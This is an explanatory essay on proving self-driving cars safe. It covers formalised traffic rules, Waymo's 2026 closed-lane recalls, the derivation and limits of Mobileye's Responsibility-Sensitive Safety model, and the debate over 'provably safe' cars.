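Traffic rules differ between places, and even a rule with the same formula may still need different parameters. The zip rule is in the German code but not in the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, the treaty on which much of that code is based. Esterle and colleagues needed to define when a lane is about to end. They chose 55 metres before the end for a German site and 20 metres for a Chinese one, because the German lane narrows much earlier.

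Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll (2019) observe in *From Specifications to Behavior* that engineers have often written driving rules into large state machines, which are hard to maintain and to transfer to markets with other rules. Separate formulas are easier to replace. If all twenty rules differed in each of the fifty American states, engineers would maintain 1,000 versions. That is a lot of work, but the number grows in proportion to the number of places rather than doubling with each new one.

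Published formalisations are still far from complete. In 2020, Esterle and colleagues discussed about a dozen motorway rules and wrote formulas for six. They left out pedestrians, cyclists, parking, breakdowns, limited visibility, indicator signals, signs and lane markings, and knew of no comprehensive set of formalised traffic rules at the time. In 2025, Manas and colleagues found that researchers had extended the work from motorways to right of way and traffic lights at urban intersections. But encoding a whole traffic code was still laborious, and most projects began with a subset. The US Federal Highway Administration started work on a prototype database of traffic regulations for self-driving cars in 2021.

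### How human drivers score against the formulas

Engineers can test a formula against recordings of real traffic. If nearly every driver violates it, the formula is probably wrong. Esterle and colleagues checked their six rules against every vehicle in recordings from a merging road in Germany and a motorway merge in China.

About 1 per cent of drivers broke the zip rule at the German site and a little over 2 per cent at the Chinese one. In both countries, drivers left too little distance to the vehicle behind in the new lane in roughly one in four lane changes. German drivers were too close to the car ahead about 8 per cent of the time, and Chinese drivers about 4 per cent.

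The comparison between countries deserves little weight, because each had only one site, the recordings concentrate on dense traffic, and the Chinese drivers were judged by German law. The results also depend on the definitions, since the same driver can comply with one formula for safe distance and regularly violate another. An earlier study by other researchers found far fewer violations of the safe distance, and Esterle and colleagues explain the difference by the one-second reaction time they included. For two cars with equal speed and equal brakes, the required gap is zero without a reaction time and 28 metres at 100 kilometres an hour with it.

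*Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) applied a similar method to the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic. Drivers often broke the speed-limit rule. The researchers concluded that self-driving cars need knowledge of how people behave, as well as the static rules, to drive more flexibly and more like humans. They also warned that each additional rule needs its own measurable definition and can add a lot of programming and running time.

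Driving habits are a kind of unwritten rule. If most traffic on a road moves slightly above the limit, a car that keeps to the limit is lawful but will surprise the drivers behind it. Engineers can add the custom to the specification, but then proving that the car meets the specification no longer shows that it obeys the law. Otherwise, they must accept a car that drives differently from the traffic around it.

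### The situations

Adding vehicles increases the number of situations in which a rule has to hold, but it doesn't make the specification's text longer. "Always keep a safe distance" is the same formula on an empty road as in a queue.

Suppose vehicles approach a junction from several directions and the ego vehicle can cross before or after each of them. With n vehicles there are up to 2ⁿ orderings, or 8 for three vehicles, 1,024 for ten and more than a million for twenty. But if ten vehicles arrive in single file, only eleven orderings are possible, because if the ego vehicle crosses after the fifth, it also crosses after the first four.

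Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll make the situations manageable by dividing the free space around each vehicle into four regions: in front, behind, left and right. A short label then describes the ego vehicle's position, such as "to the right of the first car and behind the second". There are up to 4² = 16 labels for two vehicles and 4⁵ = 1,024 for five, although many describe places that don't exist on a given road.

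A manoeuvre is a sequence of labels over time. Passing on the left, for example, is "behind, left, in front". The planner connects two regions only if they are next to each other at two successive moments, and each path through the resulting network is a possible manoeuvre. It then checks the paths against traffic rules written in temporal logic. Treating many slightly different trajectories as one manoeuvre saves a great deal of work. However, Esterle and colleagues concede that the planner may have to check many paths, because it doesn't know beforehand which ones the car can physically drive.

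The labels leave out speeds, distances and road conditions. To include these, engineers often describe a scenario by a list of parameters, such as each car's speed, the gap between cars and the road's grip. If there are k parameters and each can take m values, there are mᵏ scenarios. With ten values each, six parameters give a million scenarios and twelve give a trillion. At one millisecond per scenario, a computer would need about 17 minutes to check the first set and 32 years to check the second. Even then it would have checked only the chosen values, and a car that behaves safely at 50 and 60 kilometres an hour might still fail at 57.

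### The computation

Checking one recorded drive takes little computation. Esterle and colleagues convert each formula into an automaton, and a program moves through its states as the recording plays. For a ten-second plan with ten moments per second, checking twenty rules takes about 2,000 such moves. Rules about several vehicles take more. The zip rule concerns the ego vehicle, a car ahead of it and a car in the lane that ends. With twenty other vehicles around, there are 20 × 19 = 380 ways to fill the other two roles.

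A proof has to cover every drive the model allows, and the simplest way to do that is to check every state. Suppose each vehicle has three possible lanes, 100 positions and ten speeds, which gives it 3,000 possible states. Five vehicles together then have 3,000⁵ states, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁷. A program checking a billion states per second would take nearly eight years. Adding a sixth vehicle would multiply the time by 3,000, to about 23,000 years.

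These figures rule out verification by checking every state one by one, but they don't show that verification is impossible. A one-line proof shows that (a + b)² equals a² + 2ab + b² for infinitely many pairs of numbers, and a calculation about braking can likewise cover every speed at once. Engineers can also divide the problem, either by comparing the ego vehicle with one other car at a time, as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety does, or by building a large proof from smaller ones.

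### Driving into a closed lane

Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly entered closed freeway lanes in 2026. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator in July, lists six cases in April of cars driving past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo changed the software, and by 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had the update.

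*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that a new recall filing lists eight further incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles cited three cars that entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another Waymo tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November the department barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

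Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or an injury from the closed-lane events, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). By that account, the cars satisfied the formula "no collision, ever". The department still found that they posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because workers, vehicles and equipment were present in the construction zones. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the same phrase.

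The cause of the autumn events is not publicly known in any detail. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a description of the fault as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, which does not explain why the cars behaved this way. In late November Waymo was still working on a remedy. The July filing attributes the spring events to software that gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or" did not recognise the construction zone. Nothing published establishes that the same faults returned in the autumn.

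The "and/or" in the July filing is important for verification because it covers two different kinds of error. If a car fails to recognise a construction zone, the error is in sensing, and a proof that assumes accurate sensing doesn't apply. If the car recognises the zone but gives priority to avoiding something else, the error is in the driving policy. A proof could detect that error if the specification included a rule about closed lanes and ranked it correctly.

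The six motorway formulas from 2020 include no rule against entering a closed lane, because their scope excludes signs and lane markings. A car could satisfy all six while driving through a row of cones. Engineers could easily add such a rule, but they would have to define "closed". A line of cones, a sign on the ramp or a police car weaving across the road to hold traffic back can all close a lane. Engineers would also need a rule for a car that is already inside the closure, since stopping among the workers may be no safer than driving out slowly.

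Waymo's other recall in November concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked the officer from view, Claims Journal reports. Whatever went wrong in the software, the event illustrates how much depends on the wording of a rule. "Stay stopped while an officer signals you to stop" no longer applies once a lorry hides the officer. A safer version is

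□ ( stop-signal → stopped U go-signal )

Here the car waits until the officer waves it on. But if the officer leaves first, the car waits forever, so this version needs an exception too.

### Learning the rules instead of listing them

People learn to drive from a short handbook and practice, without a list of a million subsets, and then cope with situations that no one described to them. A car might do the same by learning from recorded traffic or by using a language model given the text of the law. If so, the growth of the specification would be a problem only for engineers who choose to write one.

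A policy that learns from data can drive without a list of situations, but the data doesn't supply a standard for judging its driving. In the German and Chinese recordings, about one lane change in four leaves too little room behind, and nothing marks these as mistakes for a policy trained to imitate the motorists. Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll add that rules learned from data do not transfer when the traffic rules change. All recordings made before a change in the law show people obeying the old one.

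Language models address a different part of the problem by working from the legal text. Manas and colleagues describe a system that retrieves the applicable traffic laws and uses a language model to interpret them for the planner. When the car approaches a school bus with flashing lights, for example, the system finds the relevant law and determines that the car should stop. The system can also handle regional differences and distinguish binding laws from advice. Manas and colleagues regard it as experimental but see promise in using language models for legal advice.

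However, getting a car to obey the law may be harder than finding the law. According to Claims Journal, NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses, and most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed a fix. Waymo therefore evidently knew the rule when most of the violations happened.

To support a proof, a language model would have to translate the law into formulas accurately. In the experiment by Zin and colleagues, GPT-4.1 got at most 75 per cent of the twenty rules right. If errors were independent, the chance of getting all twenty right at that rate would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 per cent. A model that got each rule right 99 per cent of the time would get all twenty right in about 82 per cent of attempts, but would get a code of 200 rules entirely right in only about 13 per cent.

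Newer models and automatic checks will probably reduce the errors, and translating a traffic code will quite plausibly soon take little effort, but a translation can't recover numbers that the code leaves out. The StVO, for example, doesn't specify how many cars make traffic dense. A model can propose eight cars within 20 metres, as the engineers did, but a court or a regulator could still reject that threshold.

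Easy translation would also leave the other kinds of growth unchanged. Ten vehicles at a junction would still allow up to 1,024 orderings, and a program would still have to show that the car behaves properly in each one.

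## Proving that a car never causes a crash

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's 2017 model, avoids much of this growth. It replaces the traffic code with five short rules and compares the ego vehicle with one other road user at a time. Its guarantee is also weaker than "no collision, ever", because a car that follows the rules may still be in a crash but should never cause one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the *duty of care*, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. Drivers could not drive at all if they prepared for everything others might do, so they assume some reasonable worst case, which RSS expresses in numbers.

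The interpretation should be *sound*, meaning that it agrees with how people interpret the law; *useful*, so that a car following it doesn't block traffic; and *efficiently verifiable*, so that engineers can prove that a car complies without tracing the consequences of every action into the distant future. A rule can be cautious without being useful. For example, a car that must never make anyone else slow down could hardly ever change lanes in dense traffic.

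"Sound" here means that RSS agrees with human judgement, whereas in logic a sound method proves only true statements. A proof can't settle whether RSS agrees with human judgement, because that is a question about people. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* tries to show this agreement case by case. It applies the model to 37 kinds of situation that, according to an American study of crash data from 2004, precede about 99.4 per cent of crashes involving light vehicles.

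The five rules are ones that a driving instructor might give:

1. Stay far enough back that you never run into the vehicle ahead.
2. Move in front of or beside others only where there is room.
3. Never insist on your priority if another driver fails to yield.
4. Take extra care wherever something blocks your view.
5. Prevent any crash you can, unless that would lead to a different one.

### The safe following distance

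The first rule is the easiest to make exact. Suppose two cars are driving in a single lane and neither ever reverses. The front car brakes hard without warning. The rear car takes a moment to respond, and in the worst case it is accelerating during that moment. Then it brakes too. The distance between them was safe if the rear car still stops short of the front car. The smallest safe distance is

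d_min = max(0, v_r·ρ + ½·a_accel·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_accel)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max))

The symbols have these meanings:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars when the front car starts to brake.
- ρ is the response time of the rear car.
- a_accel is the strongest acceleration that the rear car may apply during the response time.
- b_min is the weakest braking that the rear car may apply afterwards.
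- b_max is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a_accel = 2, b_min = 5 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. During the response time, the rear car covers 10 + 0.25 = 10.25 metres and speeds up to 21 metres per second. It then needs 21²/10 = 44.1 metres to stop, for a total of 54.35 metres. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 metres. The gap must be at least 54.35 − 25 = 29.35 metres, or about a second and a half of driving.

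The result depends heavily on the parameters. This table changes one value at a time and keeps both cars at 20 metres per second:

| Value changed | Smallest safe gap (metres) |
|---|---|
| None | 29.35 |
| ρ = 1 second | 44.40 |
| b_min = 7 | 16.75 |
| b_max = 10 | 34.35 |
| b_max without limit | 54.35 |

In the last row, the front car can stop instantly, so the rear car has to leave a gap as long as its whole stopping distance. If cars are 4.5 metres long, a lane at this speed carries about 2,100 cars an hour with gaps of 29.35 metres and about 1,200 with gaps of 54.35 metres.

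A larger b_max means the proof covers more real events, because the front car is less likely to brake harder than assumed, but it also makes the ego vehicle leave a longer gap and struggle to keep up with traffic. Suppose the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once. An ego vehicle that was 29.35 metres behind, responds in half a second without accelerating and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared will still hit it at about 34 kilometres an hour. The ego vehicle has kept to RSS, but the proof doesn't apply because the front car slowed down faster than b_max.

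Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, because these determine what every driver may assume about the others. The values could differ between robots and people, since robots usually respond faster, and between dry, wet and icy roads. If manufacturers chose the values, a company could make its cars more agile simply by assuming that others brake gently. Even ordinary values tend to produce cautious distances. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult test situations for self-driving cars, treats the RSS distances as intentionally conservative and replaces them with distances closer to the physical limit.

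### The proof, step by step

When the distance falls below d_min, RSS calls the situation *dangerous*, in a technical sense, though a passenger might notice nothing. The rear car must then make the *proper response*. For ρ seconds it may do anything that keeps its acceleration at or below a_accel. After that it must brake by at least b_min until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If it is standing still in a dangerous situation, it must not move off. The front car must not brake harder than b_max.

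Induction over time proves that a rear car following these rules never hits the front car. The proof shows that the car starts in a safe situation and that every dangerous period ends without a collision.

1. Before the rear car first moves, it can't run into anyone. It may move off only when the distance is safe, so its drive starts in a safe situation.
2. While the distance stays safe, there is no collision, because the situation has to become dangerous before the cars can touch.
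3. Suppose the distance first becomes unsafe at time t_b. Immediately before t_b it was safe. By the definition of d_min, a rear car that starts its proper response at t_b will not reach the front car, even if the front car brakes at b_max until it stops.
4. The response ends when the distance is safe again or the rear car has stopped. If it has stopped, it may not start again until the distance is safe.
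5. The next stretch of driving therefore also starts in a safe situation, and the argument repeats from step 2 for as long as the car drives.

The proof covers unlimited time, although the car checks only its present distance from the car ahead. This works because, as long as the car ahead behaves as assumed, the self-driving car can always avoid hitting it by braking, and so never enters what Fraichard calls an inevitable collision state with respect to that car. The proof doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its manoeuvres, as long as something enforces the limits.

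If all road users keep to the assumptions and respond properly, no one hits anyone. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this result "utopia" and extend it from the single lane to more complicated traffic. (Other researchers have since extended RSS with proofs that a computer checks.)

### One neighbour at a time

On a road with several lanes, cars can also collide sideways. RSS defines a safe sideways distance in much the same way as the following distance. It assumes that both cars accelerate sideways towards each other as hard as permitted for ρ seconds, then brake sideways until they stop drifting. The distance is safe if a small margin μ remains between them, to allow for the slight wobble of any car in its lane.

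For example, let the response time be half a second, let sideways acceleration and braking both be 1 metre per second squared, and let μ be 10 centimetres. Two cars driving straight ahead then need 60 centimetres between them. If one is already drifting towards the other at 1 metre per second, they need 2.1 metres.

Two cars are in a dangerous situation only if both the following distance and the sideways distance are unsafe, because cars must be close in both directions to touch. The proper response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Two cars side by side are already too close lengthways, so if one drifts over, it has to stop drifting. Two cars in the same lane are already too close sideways, so if the gap between them shrinks, the rear car has to brake. Without this distinction, a car would have to brake whenever another drew level with it in the next lane.

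With twenty cars nearby, the ego vehicle makes twenty separate checks. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call these *star-shape calculations*, because lines drawn from the ego vehicle to each neighbour form a star. Each check yields either an upper limit on the ego vehicle's acceleration or no limit. If three neighbours impose limits of 2, −1 and −5 metres per second squared, an acceleration of −5 satisfies all three. The amount of computation therefore grows only in proportion to the number of vehicles.

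Checking each pair of cars separately is enough because every collision involves at least one pair. The ego vehicle must also be able to carry out all its required responses at once, and the RSS definitions are designed to ensure that it can. RSS never requires a car to speed up for one behind it, since a car in the middle of a queue could not do so without closing in on the car ahead. A car with a neighbour too close on each side must stop drifting sideways and may then move only away from each of them, so it can satisfy both requirements by holding its lateral position.

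### Oncoming traffic and junctions

If two cars are driving towards each other, RSS requires both to brake, and the one on the wrong side of the road to brake harder. Suppose both are travelling at 20 metres per second, with the same response time and acceleration as before. If the car in its own lane brakes at 3 metres per second squared and the other at 5, the safe distance is about 138 metres.

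Junctions are harder because the two cars travel in different directions, so neither is simply behind the other. RSS assigns each car to a route and gives some routes priority. A car on a side road is at a safe distance if it could still stop before entering the main route. At 10 metres per second, with the parameters of the first example, it needs 17.35 metres to stop. As long as it is farther away than that, the car on the main route can drive on normally.

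If the car on the side road enters anyway, the car on the main route must brake despite having priority, provided it was far enough away to stop. This requirement, which states the third rule exactly, also applies at traffic lights. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car stuck in the middle of a junction while its own light is red. A driver who approaches on green with enough distance to stop must brake for it, because a green light gives priority but does not permit drivers to ignore anyone in the way.

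RSS also covers a car that creeps over the line so slowly that neither of these descriptions fits. The distance is then safe if the intervals during which each car could be at the crossing point do not overlap. If they start to overlap, both cars have to brake.

Overlapping routes of different shapes can call for contradictory responses, so RSS defines every response as braking, either lengthways or sideways, relative to the car's own route. The car can then respond to one neighbour by staying on the main route and to the other by slowing down.

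### Pedestrians and hidden road users

Pedestrians have routes and priorities too. On a residential street they have priority over cars, and a person standing there could walk off in any direction. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that she accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for half a second and then slows down at the same rate, moving 50 centimetres in total. A car must be able to stay out of a circle of that radius around her. On a fast road with a pavement, cars have priority and may assume that pedestrians stay on the pavement. If someone steps out while a car still has room to stop, the car must stop.

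For a pedestrian running at 10 kilometres an hour, the paper gives a distance of roughly 15 metres. This seems to be a mistake, because the same assumptions give about 5 metres. The error is on the cautious side, but it shows that people can still apply a correct theorem with a wrong number.

The fourth rule concerns road users whom the car can't see. If the car had to assume that a vehicle might come round every corner at any speed, it could never pull out of a side street. RSS therefore limits the speed that the car must assume for hidden road users. A car passing a parked bus may assume that no one will come out from behind it faster than the limit for that place. In return, the car must not drive unreasonably fast where others can't see it.

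On a motorway, the car ahead may block the view of a stationary one. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 10 metres per second squared needs 45 metres to stop, and people commonly follow more closely than that. RSS lets the ego vehicle assume that the driver ahead is keeping a proper distance from whatever is in front. If that driver swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car, the ego vehicle may hit it even though it has done everything RSS requires.

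### Making up for other people's mistakes

Under the first four rules alone, a car could do very little as another drifted into it. It would only have to stop its own sideways movement, and it might not be moving sideways at all. John McDermid's worry about the defence "I stuck to my trajectory" would then apply fully. The fifth rule is meant to prevent this.

This rule applies when a situation is dangerous and the other driver has not responded properly. The self-driving car predicts that the other car will keep its current acceleration, or stay still once it has stopped. The self-driving car then looks for an evasive manoeuvre that avoids a collision under this prediction and ends in a safe situation. The manoeuvre must also respect the limits that all other nearby road users impose, so that it does not cause a second crash. If such a manoeuvre exists, the self-driving car must carry it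 out.

On its website, Mobileye adds that such a manoeuvre may break rules about lane lines or hard shoulders. Avoiding a crash therefore takes priority over those rules, and a car may cross a solid line when that is the only way to escape a driver on the wrong side of the road.

The fifth rule doesn't carry the same guarantee as the others. The drifting driver may notice the danger and swerve back, in which case the prediction was wrong and the evasive manoeuvre may lead to the crash it was meant to avoid. The theorem doesn't cover whether the manoeuvre succeeds, and it still holds with the fifth rule added only because the car keeps all its other duties during the manoeuvre.

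### A rear car with better brakes

The formula for d_min compares where the two cars stop, which is enough if the gap is smallest at the end. The original proof ensures this by assuming that b_min is less than b_max, so the rear car brakes less hard than the front car. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is therefore slower, and the gap keeps shrinking until both cars have stopped.

*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) examined what happens without this assumption. Intel, Mobileye's parent company, supported the project, which aimed to check RSS from outside and improve it. The paper confirmed the formula for common situations but found that, in the calculation, a rear car with better brakes could pass through the front car and still stop behind it.

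Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 metres per second and brakes at 9 metres per second squared. The front car is travelling at 20 and brakes at 4. Both start to brake at the same moment.

Rear car's stopping distance: 30²/18 = 50 metres

Front car's stopping distance: 20²/8 = 50 metres

d_min = 50 − 50 = 0 metres

The cars need a gap of at least 10 metres, although the formula gives a minimum gap of zero. The rear car starts 10 metres per second faster but brakes harder by 9 − 4 = 5 metres per second squared, so the two speeds match after two seconds. By then the rear car has covered 42 metres and the front car 32.

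To correct the formula, Koopman and colleagues add a second distance and require the larger of the two. In compact form, let u be the difference in speed at the end of the response time:

u = v_r − v_f + (a_accel + b_max)·ρ

The second distance is

(v_r − v_f)·ρ + ½·(a_accel + b_max)·ρ² + u²/(2·(b_min − b_max))

It applies when the rear car is faster at the end of the response time, has the better brakes, and reaches the front car's speed before the front car has stopped. In the example, ρ is zero, so u is 10 and the distance is 10²/10 = 10 metres.

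The original theorem is still true, because it included the assumption. A car that uses one high value of b_max for all traffic will rarely meet the problem. If the rear car in the example assumed that the car in front might brake at 9 metres per second squared, the formula would require a gap of about 28 metres. The problem arises when engineers try to shorten the gap by estimating how hard the particular vehicle ahead, such as a loaded lorry, can brake. This is an obvious way to make RSS more useful, but it takes the car outside the conditions of the proof.

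### Ice, hills and measurement errors

The formula treats b_min as a known number, but how hard a car can brake depends on its tyres, the road surface and the slope. On a road that descends at an angle θ, the strongest possible braking is about

g·(μ·cos θ − sin θ)

Here g is 9.8 metres per second squared, and μ now stands for the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. With a coefficient of 0.7, a car can brake at 6.9 metres per second squared on level ground and at 5.9 on a slope that falls one metre in ten. On ice, with a coefficient of 0.1, it can brake at about 1 on level ground and not at all on that slope, so no following distance is safe there.

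Curves have a similar effect because the tyres must supply the force for turning as well as for braking. If they can provide 7 metres per second squared of acceleration in total and a bend uses 5, only 4.9 remains for braking, because the two combine like the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle.

In the first worked example, lowering b_min from 5 to 1 for level ice increases the required gap from 29 metres to 206. Koopman and colleagues calculate that at 25 metres per second, a car on ice needs a gap of more than half a kilometre if the car ahead is on a good surface. Two cars on the same road can differ in this way. In snow, the lead car may have its wheels in cleared tracks while the car behind is slightly to one side, on ice.

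They also list events that violate the assumptions. A boulder may stop the lead car faster than any brakes could, a lorry may spill its load of slime eels, as has happened, or the ego vehicle's own brakes may overheat. In their most elaborate case, the lead car slides down an icy hill into a valley, partway up the other side, and then backwards into the ego vehicle, which has kept a large distance but can't stop either.

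Measurement errors are less dramatic but constant. If the ego vehicle in the first example measures the front car's speed as 20 metres per second when it is really 19, its following distance will be 2.4 metres too short. A margin can cover errors up to a fixed size, but sensor noise has no strict upper limit, so there is always a tiny chance that a run of bad readings exceeds the margin. Averaging over many readings would reduce that chance, but a car that has to brake within half a second can't wait for them. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that if the sensors miss the car ahead altogether, there is no longer any guarantee that the ego vehicle will obey the rule against hitting someone from behind.

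Assuming the worst case everywhere would cover much of this, but hardly anyone would accept a car that keeps half a kilometre away from others on a warm summer day. Koopman and colleagues propose instead to divide a car's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is designed to drive itself, into many small regions called *micro operational design domains*. One might be flat, dry motorway at around 55 miles an hour, and another icy hills. Each has its own limits on friction, slope and braking, so engineers can prove that a given following distance is safe there. A separate part of the software determines which domain the car is in.

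The car's choice of domain is a matter of probability. The car might combine its measurements with prior expectations, for instance that bridges freeze before other roads, or that a child often follows a ball into the street. Koopman and colleagues argue that the method separates safety within a domain, which engineers can prove, from whether the car has picked the right domain, which they can only estimate. They admit that this may look like merely moving the uncertainty elsewhere.

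The separation is useful, but moving from one domain to another can break the proof, because the induction assumes that the car starts at a safe distance. A car that is 29 metres behind another on a dry road and then meets ice is suddenly 177 metres too close, so the proof for icy roads doesn't apply. The car has to adopt the icy distance before it reaches the ice. Koopman and colleagues suggest slowing down ahead of a bridge in near-freezing weather for this reason, but they left the mathematics of the transitions for later work.

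### RSS in standards and products

RSS has influenced technical standards more through its assumptions than through its formula. IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in 2022, lists the minimum assumptions about other road users that a safety model must consider in given scenarios. The IEEE working group excludes perception and prediction errors from its scope and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. It presents the standard as technology-neutral, so a company can comply without using RSS.

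A guide from April 2025 explains how to apply the standard, including how to find values for its assumptions, and an amendment from May 2026 covers more scenarios and kinds of road user (IEEE, 2026). The group's eight voting members include Waymo, Zoox, Aurora and Nvidia, but not Mobileye. A Chinese industry standard from 2019 follows RSS more closely. According to Mobileye, it bases its definitions of minimum safe distance, dangerous situation and proper response on RSS.

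Mobileye also sells RSS as part of its products. It writes in its annual report for 2025 that RSS constrains the driving decisions of SuperVision, a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel but requires them to watch the road. By the end of that year, the company had delivered more than 350,000 of these systems to Zeekr, Polestar and other brands, while its systems for driving without supervision were still to come. In the largest use of RSS so far, the driver is therefore a second safeguard, so a good safety record would not show how RSS performs alone.

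That may change soon. In June 2026, Mobileye (2026) announced its own robotaxi service, to start in an American city in 2027. Mobileye (2026) reports that by September its driverless system accounted for more than 60 per cent of the valid German permits for testing cars that need no human driver under set conditions. Mobileye's *MaaS and robotaxis at scale* (2026) explains that an independent layer of software also checks every driving decision in these cars.

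The certification body TÜV SÜD gave Mobileye's safety management system a formal recommendation in March 2026, after a year-long review. According to Mobileye (2026), the review examined the company's processes, policies and division of responsibilities. It assessed how Mobileye organises its work and did not check the theorem.

*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) adapts the model to cars that run some driving functions on remote computers. A slow connection would lengthen ρ, and in the first worked example each extra half second adds about 15 metres to the safe following distance.

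Mobileye says its goal for the driving policy is zero failures, while its goal for perception is the longest possible average time between failures. On the same page, it states that RSS guarantees "that accidents will never be caused by the AV agent". This is true within the RSS model, which sets limits on braking, acceleration and the speeds of hidden road users, but a reader could easily take it as a claim about real streets.

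### The dispute over "provably safe" cars

A 2024 discussion on the internet forum LessWrong centered on this difference. It began when Manheim (2024), in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, responded to critics of "provably safe AI", the idea of attaching mathematical guarantees to AI systems. The critics held that proofs are of little use in the messy physical world, and Manheim offered self-driving cars as a counterexample.

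His plan has three layers. The bottom layer is a small operating system whose code engineers have proved free of certain faults, such as memory errors. The middle layer is the sensors, whose failure rates engineers estimate as they do for other hardware. The top layer is RSS, which determines what the car may do. The policy can be a neural network that no one knows how to verify, because a simple, proven program checks its output and blocks anything that RSS forbids. If each layer works as intended, the car has a small and known risk of causing a crash.

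The computer scientist Tom Dietterich replied that this is standard safety engineering, which handles known hazards well but has difficulty with unknown ones. A perception system can learn how uncertain it is about things similar to its training data, but nobody can guarantee that it will recognise something entirely new. Prediction has the same weakness, since the road contains toddlers, deer, kangaroos and new kinds of vehicle. He concluded that "safety in an open world cannot be proved". He suggested the name "provable safety modulo assumptions" (apart from the assumptions) and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink those assumptions.

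Manheim accepted the general point and changed the title of his post, but he denied that it affects his narrower claim that a car can be designed not to cause crashes. He argued that code without memory errors is worth having even though it doesn't stop anyone from tricking an employee into revealing a password. This argument is fair for the car's decisions but weaker for the perception they depend on. A car that doesn't recognise a kangaroo will break the rules of RSS without detecting the violation, and a failure rate for familiar objects doesn't measure how often this will happen.

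Another commenter, whom Manheim addresses as Oliver, objected more sharply to Manheim's claim that cars following RSS would only "have" accidents if their sensors were wrong. He called it plainly false, since the road might be slippery or the car might misread the road's layout, and complained that the rules don't even mention pedestrians. When Manheim pointed out that the paper does cover them, Oliver conceded the point but called the treatment cursory and said it amounts to assuming that pedestrians follow RSS too. Manheim changed "have" to "cause" and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump out, other illegal acts, and meteors.

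Oliver still maintained that RSS would permit reckless driving near pedestrians if its assumptions about them were wrong. Manheim answered by citing the paper's provisions, including the priority of pedestrians on residential streets and the circle of 50 centimetres. But the circle supports Oliver's point, because it is based on the assumption that a person who starts to move slows down after half a second. A child who keeps accelerating at the same rate covers 2.25 metres in a second and a half. With these parameters, a car could satisfy RSS while passing a metre from the child at normal speed, and still hit her. Larger parameters would prevent this, but cars would have to drive more slowly on every street where people stand about.

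A third participant doubted that a simple program could supervise a learned policy. He thought the program would either restrict the car so much that it drove badly or permit actions nobody had proved safe. Manheim thought the task was manageable because most of RSS comes down to limiting speed, and because the hardest rule, the fifth, isn't needed to show that the car is not at fault. Manheim is probably right about following another car, since the program only has to cap the acceleration, but at a junction it also has to know everyone's route and priority.

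Changing "have" to "cause" saved Manheim's claim but made it a claim about causation. Cameras can record whether two cars touched, but it is harder to determine whether one of them caused the crash, as another commenter pointed out with several examples. If a saboteur pours oil on the road, the crash is presumably his doing. If the oil comes from an overturned lorry, it may be the lorry driver's. If the road is icy, perhaps the city should have salted it. RSS formally assigns responsibility to whoever failed to respond properly. Read literally, that rule makes a car that skids on unseen ice responsible because it failed to brake by at least b_min, even though its driving policy gave the right command.

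## Deciding who is at fault

When people ask who or what caused a crash, they can mean several different things.

### Cause, responsibility, blame and liability

Suppose three vehicles are travelling at 20 metres per second. A taxi follows the ego vehicle at a distance of 15 metres, and a van cuts in just ahead of the ego vehicle. The ego vehicle brakes at 6 metres per second squared, which is lawful. The taxi driver reacts one second later, brakes just as hard, and hits the ego vehicle from behind at a relative speed of about 22 kilometres an hour, but neither vehicle hits the van.

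In the everyday sense, an event is a *cause* of a crash if the crash would not have happened without it. This crash has at least three causes. It would not have happened if the van had stayed in its lane or the taxi had been 21 metres back. If the ego vehicle had braked at 5 metres per second squared instead of 6, the taxi would have stopped about 1.7 metres short.

*Responsibility* is the assignment of the crash to one or more road users under a stated rule, and the result depends on the rule. *Blame* is the disapproval people direct at someone, and a witness might well blame the van driver. *Legal liability* is the duty to pay. A court could divide it between the taxi and the van, and in some countries the owner of the ego vehicle might owe a share too.

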